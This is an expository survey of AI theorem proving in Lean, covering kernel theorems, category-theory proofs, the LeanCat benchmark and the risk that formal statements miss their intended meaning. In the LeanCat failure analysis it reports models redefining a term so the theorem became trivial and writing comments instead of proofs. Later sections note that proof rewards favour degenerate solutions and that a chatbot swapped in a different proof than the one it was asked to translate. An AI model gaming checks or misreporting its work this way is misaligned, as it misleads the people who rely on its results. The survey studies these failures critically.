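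The September proof covers only a fluid acted on by an outside force. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20.

Other new theorems needed much less steering. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A result close to the core of analysis followed later that month. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya and restriction conjectures. Local smoothing concerns how much better behaved a wave looks when averaged over a short time than at a single instant.

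OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, also from October, required more human work on the formal statement. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a rigorous construction in four dimensions. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work that the construction relies on, so the system did not find all of the mathematics by itself.

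The Riemann hypothesis was different again, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the new proof is of Mathlib's version of the statement. There was no paper to translate, so Alpöge and Claude had to find new mathematics to prove a fixed formal statement.

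*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's note on how the claimed proof was developed. The timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. The argument grew out of Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem about equations over finite number systems. That method limits the number N of solutions by constructing a non-zero polynomial of degree d that vanishes m times at each solution. Such a polynomial has at most d zeros, counted with repetition, so N is at most d/m. Over the ordinary integers, "vanishing m times" has no obvious meaning. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for a substitute, which uses a long chain of maps between spaces of highly symmetric functions.

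The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, but Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of it. The outline did not help other experts much either. One said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean proof was the only reason to take the outline seriously.

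Quanta Magazine also judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. An earlier attempt by Claude on the hypothesis had produced a weaker theorem about the zeros, for which the human and AI contributions were easier to separate. Claude found the result, and while two Anthropic mathematicians worked through it to understand it, another staff member produced the Lean version with Claude.

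Formal proofs can be easier to follow than this one, and an AI proof can convince people without being formal. In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis*, human experts have worked through that proof.

### Theorems from analysis in a benchmark

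Nobody is likely to use 10,000 agents to prove a lemma about kernels. The benchmark by Cao and colleagues is a better guide to what a prover can do with an ordinary budget. It has 110 theorems, 93 of them from Wikipedia and a related list of notable theorems. People tried to choose theorems that had no formal proof online, and they wrote the formal statements themselves. The models could not search the web during the test.

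Several of the twenty theorems in the test are from analysis and probability. The table gives six, including one about matrices that is closely related to Markov kernels. "Lines" is the number of lines of Lean code, excluding comments and blank lines. "Coverage" is Claude Opus 4.7's estimate of how much of the required material was already in Mathlib.

| Theorem | What it states | Lines | Coverage |
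|---|---|---|---|
| Difference sets | If a set of real numbers has positive length, the differences between its members fill an interval around 0. | 279 | 80% |
| Kolmogorov's three series (one direction) | If a sum of independent random terms converges with probability 1, three simpler series converge as well. | 333 | 55% |
| Banach–Mazur | Every separable normed space has an exact copy inside the continuous functions on [0, 1]. | 885 | 55% |
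| Condorcet's jury theorem | If independent voters are each right more often than not, a large majority vote is almost always right. | 649 | 35% |
| Anderson's theorem | A symmetric convex region captures the most of a symmetric, single-peaked distribution when it is centred on the peak. | 1,093 | 35% |
| Sinkhorn's theorem | Rescaling the rows and columns of a square matrix of positive numbers can make every row and column add up to 1. | 1,232 | 35% |

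Sinkhorn's theorem produces a matrix that is a Markov kernel and leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. The theorem has the longest code in the table, though it is not deep. Code tends to be longer where Mathlib covers less.

The Banach–Mazur theorem shows what fills those lines. On paper, the proof takes a paragraph.

1. Let K be the set of continuous linear maps from the space E to the real numbers that never enlarge a vector. With a suitable notion of closeness, K is compact, and its topology comes from a distance.
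2. Each vector v in E gives a continuous function on K, which sends a map φ to φ(v). The largest absolute value of this function equals the length of v.
3. The Cantor set, a set of points scattered through [0, 1], can be mapped continuously onto K. Each function on K therefore gives a function on the Cantor set with the same largest value.
4. Extend that function to all of [0, 1] by drawing straight lines across the gaps.

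Each step depends on a general theorem, which the prover has to build if Mathlib lacks a convenient version.

Claude's scores with and without a proof plan cover all twenty theorems together, so they don't measure analysis separately. Claude tended to give up when a proof was complicated or Lean kept rejecting it. Cao and colleagues traced some failures during the construction of the benchmark to mistakes in their own formal statements or gaps in the written proofs. They fixed the gaps by splitting the argument into smaller lemmas.

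The selection probably makes the benchmark easier for provers than research in analysis would be. Cao and colleagues kept a theorem only if its basic concepts looked feasible to formalize without extensive changes to Mathlib's core, so a theorem about an operator that nobody has defined yet would have been left out. Number theory and combinatorics account for 52 of the 110 theorems, largely because their statements are easy to write in Lean.

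### The free quantum field

Douglas and colleagues' work on quantum field theory comes closer to kernels. They formalized the known construction of the free field in four-dimensional space-time and proved in Lean that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a standard list of requirements for a quantum field theory. The free field describes particles that do not interact.

The starting point is a kernel K(x, y) that gives the correlation between the field's values at x and y. If there were only time and no space, the kernel for a particle of mass m would be

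K(s, t) = exp(−m|s − t|)/(2m),

a multiple of the Laplacian kernel. In four dimensions, K(x, y) grows without limit as x approaches y. The usual test for positive definiteness therefore makes no sense, since it needs the values K(x, x). The remedy is to replace the finite list of weights with a smooth function f, and to require that the double integral of f(x)K(x, y)f(y), written C(f, f), is never negative.

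The four steps that prove the Gaussian kernel positive definite also prove that exp(−C(f − g, f − g)/2) is positive definite, where f and g are functions instead of points. Minlos's theorem then implies that a random field with correlation C exists.

One of the axioms, reflection positivity, is another test of the same type. It requires the total to be non-negative when all times are positive and one of the two times changes sign. In the case without space, the reflected kernel is

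K(−s, t) = exp(−m(s + t))/(2m) = exp(−ms)·exp(−mt)/(2m).

This is a positive multiple of g(s)g(t), with g(t) = exp(−mt), so it passes. In four dimensions, a Fourier transform in the three space directions reduces the problem to many copies of this one, each with its own mass. The calculation is short, but a formal proof must also show that every integral exists and that the Fourier transform can be moved inside the integral.

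### An error bound, with its side conditions

The same kind of bookkeeping appears in learning theory. Suppose that someone estimates the average value of a function f over a whole population from n independent samples x₁, …, xₙ, and chooses f after seeing the samples. The bound then has to hold for every candidate function at once. Let the candidates be all functions in an RKHS with norm at most B, and let X be a random member of the population. The average size of the largest error is at most

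B·√(E k(X, X)/n),

where E denotes the average over the population. For the Gaussian kernel, k(X, X) is always 1, so the bound is B/√n. With B = 5 and 10,000 samples, it is 0.05.

The proof on paper has four steps.

1. By the reproducing property, f(x) = ⟨f, kₓ⟩. The true average of f is therefore ⟨f, μ⟩, where μ is the average of the random function k_X.
2. The error for f is the inner product of f with the difference D between μ and the average of kₓ₁, …, kₓₙ. Over all f with norm at most B, its largest absolute value is B‖D‖.
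3. The average of ‖D‖² is at most E k(X, X)/n, because the samples are independent and the cross terms average to zero.
4. The average of ‖D‖ is at most the square root of the average of ‖D‖².

The Lean proof needs more than this, starting with step 1, where μ is an average of functions instead of numbers and the proof moves an inner product inside that average. This is valid if k_X is integrable, which means roughly that its average length is finite. Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so familiar rules fail without this condition. For example, the functions 1 + exp(−x²) and −1 are not integrable on the real line, so both integrals are 0 in Mathlib, but their sum exp(−x²) has integral √π. Mathlib also sets the integral to 0 if the space of values is not complete, so the theorem must assume that the RKHS is complete.

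The prover also has to show that k_X is a legitimate random quantity. If the kernel is continuous, the identity

‖kₓ − k_y‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y)

shows that kₓ changes continuously with x. A textbook might not mention this step.

Swapping a limit and an integral needs similar care. Let fₙ equal n on the interval (0, 1/n) and 0 elsewhere. Each fₙ has integral 1, but at every point the values eventually become 0, so the integral of the limit is 0. A proof that makes the swap must justify it, for example by giving a single integrable function that is at least as large as the absolute value of every function in the sequence. A model that has learned from ordinary mathematical writing may leave out the justification, and Lean will reject the step.

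Even basic arithmetic causes trouble in Lean. The sample size n is a natural number, and Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/n is 0 for every n above 1 unless n is first converted to a real number. Measures in Mathlib take values in the non-negative real numbers with infinity added, where subtraction stops at zero, so 0.2 − 0.6 is 0. A prover that works with probabilities has to convert them to real numbers before using ordinary algebra, and must show that they are finite.

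These conditions rarely make a theorem deep, but they add goals, and an agent can use up its budget on them. A better formulation can remove many of them. For example, learning theorists often use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. For a fixed sample, the same calculation bounds this complexity by B√(k(x₁, x₁) + … + k(xₙ, xₙ))/n. The average is a finite sum over 2ⁿ sign patterns, so integrability is not an issue. It becomes an issue again when the sample is also random.

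### Which kernel theorems are within reach

Theorems that follow from the closure rules are now routine for automatic provers, as are composing Markov kernels and splitting a joint distribution on a standard Borel space, where Mathlib already covers measurability. The error bound above is probably routine for a strong agent too, because although it has more side conditions, none of its steps is harder than those in the benchmark.

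Other theorems still need new library work. The uniqueness of the RKHS is a small job. Mercer's theorem is a larger one. One first has to show that the operator that integrates functions against k has enough eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … and that they are continuous where the eigenvalue is not zero. Subtracting the first n terms λᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(y) from k leaves a positive definite kernel, so

λ₁e₁(x)² + … + λₙeₙ(x)² ≤ k(x, x).

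The sums on the left increase with n, and a proof must show that they converge to k(x, x). Since the sums are increasing, and both they and their limit are continuous on a closed interval, Dini's theorem then shows that the convergence is uniform. Uniform convergence makes it safe to integrate the series term by term.

Each of these steps is standard, and current systems have formalized much harder arguments. The proof would still take work because it needs a lot of background. Mercer's theorem might need a few thousand lines, judging by the size of Douglas's library for Bochner's and Minlos's theorems.

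A theorem may have been formalized even if it is not in Mathlib. A search of Mathlib alone would miss Douglas's proof of Bochner's theorem, for example. The textbook projects make such oversights more likely, because they add a lot of formal mathematics that no Mathlib reviewer has read. Before paying an agent to prove Mercer's theorem, it is worth searching other libraries and checking that any version found has the right definitions and assumptions.

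## How automatic provers perform in category theory

Proofs in category theory have few of the side conditions that lengthen proofs in analysis. They usually don't require justifying an integral or proving that a function is measurable. But they are hard for provers for other reasons, which also affect theorems about the kernel of a morphism.

Definitions in category theory build on many layers of other definitions. In Mathlib, a kernel is an equalizer, an equalizer is a limit, and a limit is defined for a functor. A functor maps the objects and morphisms of one category to those of another and preserves composition. Because kernels are limits, theorems about limits apply to them, but a prover may have to restate its goal in terms of functors before it can use those theorems.

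Universal properties cause trouble because they determine an object only up to isomorphism. The even integers, with their inclusion into the integers, are a kernel of reduction modulo 2. The integers, with the map that doubles each one, are also a kernel of it. People treat these as the same kernel on paper, but in Lean they are different types, and a theorem about one applies to the other only after someone transfers it along the isomorphism.

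Equations between composites can also look trivial on paper. Reversing a list and then applying a function to every entry gives the same result as applying the function first and then reversing. This is an example of naturality, which lets two neighbouring steps swap places. In a chain of ten morphisms, a proof may need several such swaps. A person can follow the arrows in a diagram, but for each swap a prover has to specify which equation to use, where in the chain to apply it and in which direction.

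### Monomorphisms and zero kernels

A standard small theorem shows what a prover needs. In an abelian category, such as the category of abelian groups, a morphism f from A to B is a monomorphism exactly when its kernel K is the zero object, which has exactly one morphism to and from every object. A monomorphism is a morphism f for which fg = fh implies g = h, for any morphisms g and h from any object Z to A, where fg means g followed by f. In an abelian category, every morphism has a kernel, and any two morphisms with the same start and end have a sum and a difference.

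Let ι be the map from K to A that comes with the kernel, so that fι = 0. Suppose first that f is a monomorphism.

1. Both fι and f0 are zero, so ι = 0.
2. The identity map on K and the zero map on K both give zero when followed by ι. The universal property allows only one such map, so the two are equal.
3. Every morphism to or from K equals its composite with the identity on K, so it is zero. Therefore K is the zero object.

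For the converse, suppose that K is the zero object and fg = fh.

1. Then f(g − h) = fg − fh = 0.
2. By the universal property, g − h = ιu for some u from Z to K.
3. Since K is the zero object, ι = 0. So g − h = 0, and g = h.

```
        ι         f
   K ------> A ------> B
    ^       ^
   u \     / g − h
      \   /
        Z
```

The converse, that a map with zero kernel is a monomorphism, depends on subtraction. Consider sets with one marked point, and maps that send marked points to marked points. A map from {∗, 1, 2} to {∗, 1} that sends both 1 and 2 to 1 has a zero kernel, because only ∗ goes to ∗. But it is not one-to-one, so it is not a monomorphism. A prover that uses only the universal property of the kernel will therefore never prove the converse.

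In Lean, again assuming that the file has imported Mathlib, the theorem can read:

```
open CategoryTheory CategoryTheory.Limits

theorem mono_iff_kernel_zero {C : Type*} [Category C] [Abelian C]
    {A B : C} (f : A ⟶ B) : Mono f ↔ IsZero (kernel f) := by
  constructor
  · intro hf
    have hι : kernel.ι f = 0 := by
      rw [← cancel_mono f, kernel.condition, zero_comp]
    rw [IsZero.iff_id_eq_zero, ← cancel_mono (kernel.ι f),
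      Category.id_comp, zero_comp, hι]
  · intro hK
    constructor
    intro Z g h hgh
    have hf : (g - h) ≫ f = 0 := by
      rw [Preadditive.sub_comp, hgh, sub_self]
    have hι : kernel.ι f = 0 := hK.eq_of_src _ _
    have hd : g - h = 0 := by
      rw [← kernel.lift_ι f (g - h) hf, hι, comp_zero]
    exact sub_eq_zero.mp hd
```

Lean writes composite maps in the order they are applied, so g ≫ f means g followed by f. The equation fι = 0 is kernel.condition, and the map u is kernel.lift. kernel.lift_ι is the theorem that u followed by ι equals the original map. Preadditive.sub_comp expands f(g − h), and cancel_mono cancels a monomorphism from both sides of an equation. Each line matches a step on paper, but a model that has only the argument still has to find these names.

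### LeanCat

Xu and colleagues built LeanCat to test automatic provers on category theory. They released it in December 2025 and revised it for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its 100 problems come mainly from textbooks and fall into eight groups.

| Group | Problems | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Basic properties | 18 | Monomorphisms, zero objects and similar notions |
| Adjunctions | 11 | Pairs of functors that are approximate inverses |
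| Reflective subcategories | 4 | Subcategories that contain a best approximation to every object |
| Concrete categories | 8 | Categories whose objects have underlying sets |
| Limits and colimits | 32 | Universal constructions, such as products |
| Cocompletions | 5 | Enlarging a category so that it has more colimits |
| Abelian categories | 12 | Kernels, cokernels and exact sequences |
| Monads | 10 | Functors with a multiplication and a unit |

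Xu and colleagues rated 20 of the benchmark's problems easy, 40 medium and 40 hard. Only one of the 12 problems on abelian categories is hard, compared with all five on cocompletions, so kernels of morphisms are among the easier topics.

Half of each theorem's difficulty rating came from two mathematicians, and the other half depended on how many of five AI models could prove it. The models' low scores on the hard problems are therefore expected, since those problems were rated hard partly because these models failed to prove them.

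The table shows how many problems the main systems solved. LeanBridge, the agent described earlier, searches Mathlib and revises its proof after each error. It had up to four rounds.

| System | Easy (20) | Medium (40) | Hard (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4 attempts | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 4 attempts | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, 4 attempts | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 32 attempts | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
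| LeanBridge with Gemini 3 Pro, no search | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| LeanBridge with Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| LeanBridge with GPT-5.2 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 |

For these LeanBridge results, the model received both the formal statement and an English version. With only the English version, GPT-5.2 had to write the formal statement itself, and its total fell from 24 to 14.

Rongge (2026) announced the project in the Lean community's chat, in *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*, and Jason Rute replied that the baselines were "very weak". They allowed a model only one to four calls per problem, which few people in the field do. Rute worried that a leading Lean prover might solve more than 90% of the problems immediately, and asked for tests of specialised provers with at least 32 attempts.

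Xu and colleagues' paper now includes such tests. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did best of the four specialised provers, solving nine problems, all easy. Xu and colleagues suspect these provers had adapted too closely to competition problems. They did not test the coding agents that Rute also suggested, which people were already using for this work.

Each attempt also had a limit of 50,000 tokens. With that limit, Leanstral 1.5 solved only a small fraction of the PutnamBench problems it solved with longer attempts. According to Justin K. Wang, one of LeanCat's developers, some LeanCat problems need proofs of more than 1,000 lines, which would use a good share of the 50,000 tokens even if the model made no mistakes.

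### How the proofs failed

Xu and colleagues read failed attempts at medium and hard problems and found five main types of failure.

- The mathematics was wrong. In Problem 68, which asks for a proof that something exists, a model chose an empty category, where nothing exists.
- The Lean code was invalid. In Problem 73, a model made errors such as a misplaced bracket while constructing a limit.
- The model invented library results. In Problem 3, it repeatedly used a theorem called Functor.image_preimage, which did not exist.
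- The model avoided the work. In Problem 75, it asked Lean to find a required property automatically. When that failed, it wrote comments instead of proving the missing lemma.
- The model changed the problem. In Problem 17, it wrote its own definition of a "retract", which already contained the conclusion that the object is injective. The theorem became trivial, and Lean accepted it.

Simple syntax errors were much less common than mathematical and strategic ones.

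Problem 63 combines several of these failures. Part of it is to show that every group is a filtered colimit of finitely presented groups. A finitely presented group can be described by finitely many generators and equations, and a filtered colimit is roughly a union of a growing system. For example, the rational numbers under addition are not finitely presented, but they are the union of the groups of integer multiples of 1/1!, 1/2!, 1/3! and so on, each of which has a single generator.

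GPT-5.2 needed theorems linking Mathlib's categorical notion of "finitely presented" to generators and equations. It guessed a name for one, but Lean reported that no such theorem existed. It then tried a system containing only the original group, which works only if that group is already finitely presented. In later attempts it wrote that its search results lacked the necessary lemmas, and it stopped making progress.

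Problem 59 was the only hard problem any model solved. It asks for a functor that lifts limits but is not faithful, meaning it sends two different morphisms with the same start and end to the same morphism. GPT-5.2 first tried an empty target category, which cannot work because a functor must send each object somewhere. It then chose the functor from the category of sets to a category with one object and one morphism. This functor is not faithful because it sends both the identity on a two-element set and the map that swaps the elements to that single morphism. It lifts limits because every diagram of sets has a limit and the target is trivial.

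This is the right idea, but Lean rejected the next attempt too. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the model's two-element set was in the wrong one. Moving it to the right universe takes a small wrapper, which the model at first applied incorrectly.

### Weak reasoning or missing library material?

With Gemini 3 Pro, revision without search solved 12 problems, four more than independent attempts. Some of that gain may come from the English version of the problem, which the independent attempts did not have. Adding search solved eight more, including four medium problems and one hard one.

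Search gives a model the names and statements of Mathlib results but does not improve its reasoning, so some of the failures without search came from not knowing what Mathlib contained. Even with search, Gemini failed on 80 problems. Search cannot find a lemma that nobody has written, and Wang reports that medium and hard problems commonly need extra lemmas to connect existing results.

A capable prover can write these lemmas itself, as people did when they solved most of the problems. The remaining failures therefore show only that the models did not build the missing material in four rounds. A larger budget might have been enough. The comparison also used only one model.

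Xu and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion in the ICML version. In the earlier abstract, they called revision and retrieval "strict necessities" for this kind of reasoning. They now describe in the abstract how retrieval, interaction and access to formal statements change measured performance.

### Provers in 2026

No one seems to have published LeanCat scores for 2026 models. Xu and colleagues provide the problems and scripts for running the test, but no leaderboard. Their rules require Lean 4.19.0, which was seven months old when they announced the benchmark. A newer model may therefore fail by using a theorem name that is correct only in a later version of Mathlib.

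Other evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed considerably. In *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?*, Diehl reports building a 900-line library with Claude Opus 4.6 in two 30-minute sessions, starting from the definition of a category and without using Mathlib. The model had little trouble with the Yoneda lemma, which describes maps out of the functor Hom(−, a) in terms of a single set. It also worked out how to prove the coherence equations for a monoidal category of functors.

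Diehl had to help when a proof needed a naturality equation at a particular place in a long composite. Giving the model more time to reason did not seem to improve its proofs, but feedback from Lean did. Diehl had already written this library in several other languages, and its contents are standard textbook material, so the exercise gives little evidence of how well the model would prove unfamiliar theorems.

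In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) tested Claude Code on a harder problem, Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. Cohomology assigns a numbered sequence of groups to a space and data on it. By the theorem, the groups numbered above the space's dimension are zero for a class of spaces common in algebraic geometry. Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement and gave the agent a textbook proof. The agent completed the formal proof in nine days, in about 5,000 lines. Because the statement used only Mathlib's definitions, the agent could not make the theorem trivial by redefining a term, as the model did in LeanCat's Problem 17.

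A prover can now also solve problems in which it has to supply the definitions. Axiom Math's prover has solved a lean-eval problem about a curve's Jacobian, a geometric object with a group structure. It had to define the Jacobian and a map from the curve into it, then prove their universal property. If the curve has a point with coordinates in the base field, that property determines the Jacobian up to isomorphism, so a wrong definition would have made the proof impossible.

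Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that agents can build missing library material on a much larger scale. The agents used about six billion output tokens. Several early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic attributes the later success to the Prove2Me platform, which kept a graph of the theorem statements with an English description of each, so that agents could find and reuse earlier results. Retrieval was important here too, but the agents mostly retrieved their own work.

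With budgets of this kind, current systems could probably solve most of LeanCat. Its longest known proofs are short compared with these projects, and agents now routinely write the connecting lemmas that 2025 models failed to write. A current model's performance under LeanCat's original limits is much less certain.

### Categorical libraries written by AI

AI systems now also produce reusable libraries of categorical results. *Higher-order many-sorted categorial algebras via generalized hep-derivors* (Climent Vidal, Cosme Llópez and colleagues, 2026) studies categories that also have morphisms between morphisms, morphisms between those, and so on. AI agents formalized the paper's results in Lean, with no placeholders for missing proofs and only the three standard axioms. Because the research was new, the agents could not have copied an existing formal version.

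Each result in the paper has a coloured mark showing whether the Lean theorem is equivalent to, weaker than or stronger than the printed one. Most of the weaker theorems replace an equality with an isomorphism. For example, selecting every element of a set gives back the same set on paper, but in Lean it gives a new type, whose elements each consist of an old element and a proof that it meets the selection condition. The old and new types are isomorphic but not equal, and the same is true of the algebras and functors built from them. A later proof that relies on the printed equality would need extra work.

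Ilin and Nugent found a bigger obstacle to reuse in the agent's definitions. Nugent reviewed the vanishing theorem's code as if it had been submitted to a library and judged that only one of the 62 definitions was done correctly. For example, the agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups on a topological space, although the construction makes sense much more generally. Anyone who needs the general version would have to write a new definition and then transfer the old theorems to it, which can take longer than starting over.

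After a week of review, agents spent about two weeks revising the code. They made the specific changes Nugent had requested, such as removing unnecessary assumptions from theorems. But they rarely found similar problems elsewhere on their own, and their definitions did not noticeably improve.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, takes a more favourable view of Claude's proof of the theorem. He told Anthropic that the proof showed AI formalizations to be "robust enough to be built upon", because its later layers rely on earlier ones. This shows that agents can build on their own definitions within one project. Ilin and Nugent asked whether other people could use the definitions for theorems that the agent had not considered, which is a harder requirement.

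*Tau Ceti* is a library project from the Mathlib Initiative and Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Lean FRO and its partners want AI systems to write the whole library, with reuse and generality as explicit goals. People direct and review the plans for what it should contain. Lean FRO dates the launch to July 2026 and reports that AI systems also review the code for faults.

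## Does the formal statement say what was meant

In a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean definition of Fermat's Last Theorem that contains a mistake. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts the definition, and a quick reader might miss the mistake. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

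This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof. A prover would fail or prove the opposite, and someone would look for the reason. A mistake that makes a statement weaker causes more trouble, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose a user defines positive definite kernels in Lean but gives the weights the type of non-negative real numbers. Every symmetric kernel without negative values then qualifies, including the earlier one that equals 1 when two numbers are within distance 1 of each other and 0 otherwise. Showing that this kernel is not positive definite required a weight of −1, which the user's definition does not allow. A prover could show in a few lines that the kernel is "positive definite", and Lean would accept the proof.

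The first of Buzzard's four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that AI wrote, is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. A Lean expert can usually answer this by reading the statement, but with kernels, even a short statement can have a problem that is easy to miss.

### Bounds that hold because of a default value

Suppose a mine has two pumps. A kernel κ gives the distribution of the first pump's temperature tomorrow, given its state x today, and a kernel η does the same for the second pump, given its state t. If the pumps do not affect each other, the parallel composition κ ∥ η describes both temperatures together. Let A be the temperatures at which the first pump fails and B those at which the second fails. The probability that both fail should be

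(κ ∥ η)(x, t)(A × B) = κ(x)(A) · η(t)(B).

If each pump fails with probability at most 1/10, both fail with probability at most 1/100.

Mathlib uses this formula only when both kernels are s-finite, that is, sums of countably many finite kernels. Otherwise the product may not depend measurably on the inputs, so Mathlib sets κ ∥ η to 0. Degenne explains that this is a standard trick that saves users from supplying the condition every time they write the expression. The lemmas about parallel composition assume the condition instead.

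As a result, an upper bound on a bad event can hold merely because a kernel is not s-finite. For every x, let κ(x) assign each set of temperatures the number of points in it. This κ is not s-finite, because for each input an s-finite kernel gives positive mass to at most countably many single points, while κ gives mass 1 to every temperature. If A is an interval, κ(x)(A) is infinite, but (κ ∥ η)(x, t)(A × B) is 0, so Lean accepts a proof that it is at most 1/100.

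Suppose the theorem states that there is a controller, a kernel from sensor readings to pump settings, that keeps the mass of the bad event below 1/100. If the statement allows any kernel, the prover can offer the kernel that is 0 everywhere, which gives the bad event mass 0. No engineer would describe a pump this way, but training that rewards accepted proofs would favour such easy answers.

The problem disappears if the statement requires Markov kernels, which in Lean means adding the conditions [IsMarkovKernel κ] and [IsMarkovKernel η]. A Markov kernel has total mass 1 for every input, so it is finite and therefore s-finite, and the product formula always applies. The parallel composition also has total mass 1, so "both pumps fail with probability at most 1/100" is equivalent to "at least one pump works with probability at least 99/100". The two claims are not equivalent for general kernels,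 because the zero kernel satisfies only the upper bound and a kernel with infinite mass can satisfy only the lower one.

### Inputs of probability zero

Markov kernels derived from a joint distribution can still cause trouble. Mathlib's disintegration theorem can turn the joint distribution of a sensor reading and a pump's condition into a conditional kernel, which gives the distribution of the condition for each reading.

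Suppose the reading y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the pump fails with probability 0.001 whatever the reading is. One conditional kernel gives a failure probability of 0.001 for every y. Another gives 0.001 everywhere except at y = 0.5, where it gives 1. Both are conditional kernels for the same joint distribution, because the reading 0.5 has probability zero and contributes nothing to any integral. In general, as Degenne notes, any kernel that agrees with a conditional kernel almost everywhere is also a conditional kernel.

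A theorem that the failure probability is at most 0.01 for almost every reading y is therefore true of both kernels, even though one of them makes failure certain at y = 0.5. The theorem gives no bound at any single reading that someone picks in advance. This matters if an attacker can set the reading, since the attacker's choice need not be random.

In Lean, "for every y" is ∀ y and "for almost every y" begins with ∀ᵐ, so a reader can easily miss the difference. Changing one to the other does not by itself repair the claim. Mathlib's definition of a conditional distribution selects one kernel, so a statement about its value at 0.5 is well-formed. But the joint distribution alone does not determine that value, which can depend on how the library constructs the kernel.

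There are several ways to get a useful guarantee. If every input has positive probability, as good and bad weather do, then "almost every" means "every". For a continuous reading, the theorem can bound the probability of failure given that y lies in a certain interval. A real sensor rounds its readings, so it identifies only an interval. If the failure probability is a continuous function of y and every interval has positive probability, the bound holds for every y, because a failure probability above 0.01 at one reading would also be above 0.01 at all readings close enough to it, which would contradict the theorem. The simplest option, when available, is to start with a kernel that directly describes how the pump responds to each reading, and to prove the bound for every y.

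### Statements with thousands of lines behind them

After Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, Rute (2025) asked in *Checking large AI generated projects* how anyone knows that the statement of a large AI proof is correct. Since then, the proofs and some of the statements have become much larger.

Sometimes the code does not contain the theorem a reader expects. Buzzard counts about 290 theorems with Lean code among the results OpenAI released in October 2026. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra from 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but not the headline result. OpenAI claimed only that the code went with the papers, not that it covered every main theorem.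 Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

In other cases the formal statement seems correct, but confirming this takes a lot of reading. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions.

Axiom Math has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathlib does not yet define most of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups on the list. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

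Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning doesn't apply to definitions that are too broad, because a proof that every finite simple group is on the list would still work. In the extreme case, an entry that admitted every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial.

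### Translating a proof and translating a text

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, someone has already translated a theorem faithfully into Lean, and an AI system has to turn a written proof into a Lean proof. The system succeeds if Lean accepts the proof. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text while preserving the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

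A system can turn a wrong written proof into a valid Lean proof, so a successful translation does not show that the written proof was correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the chatbot returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The usual procedure encourages this, because the system keeps revising until Lean accepts something and no one compares the accepted proof with the original.

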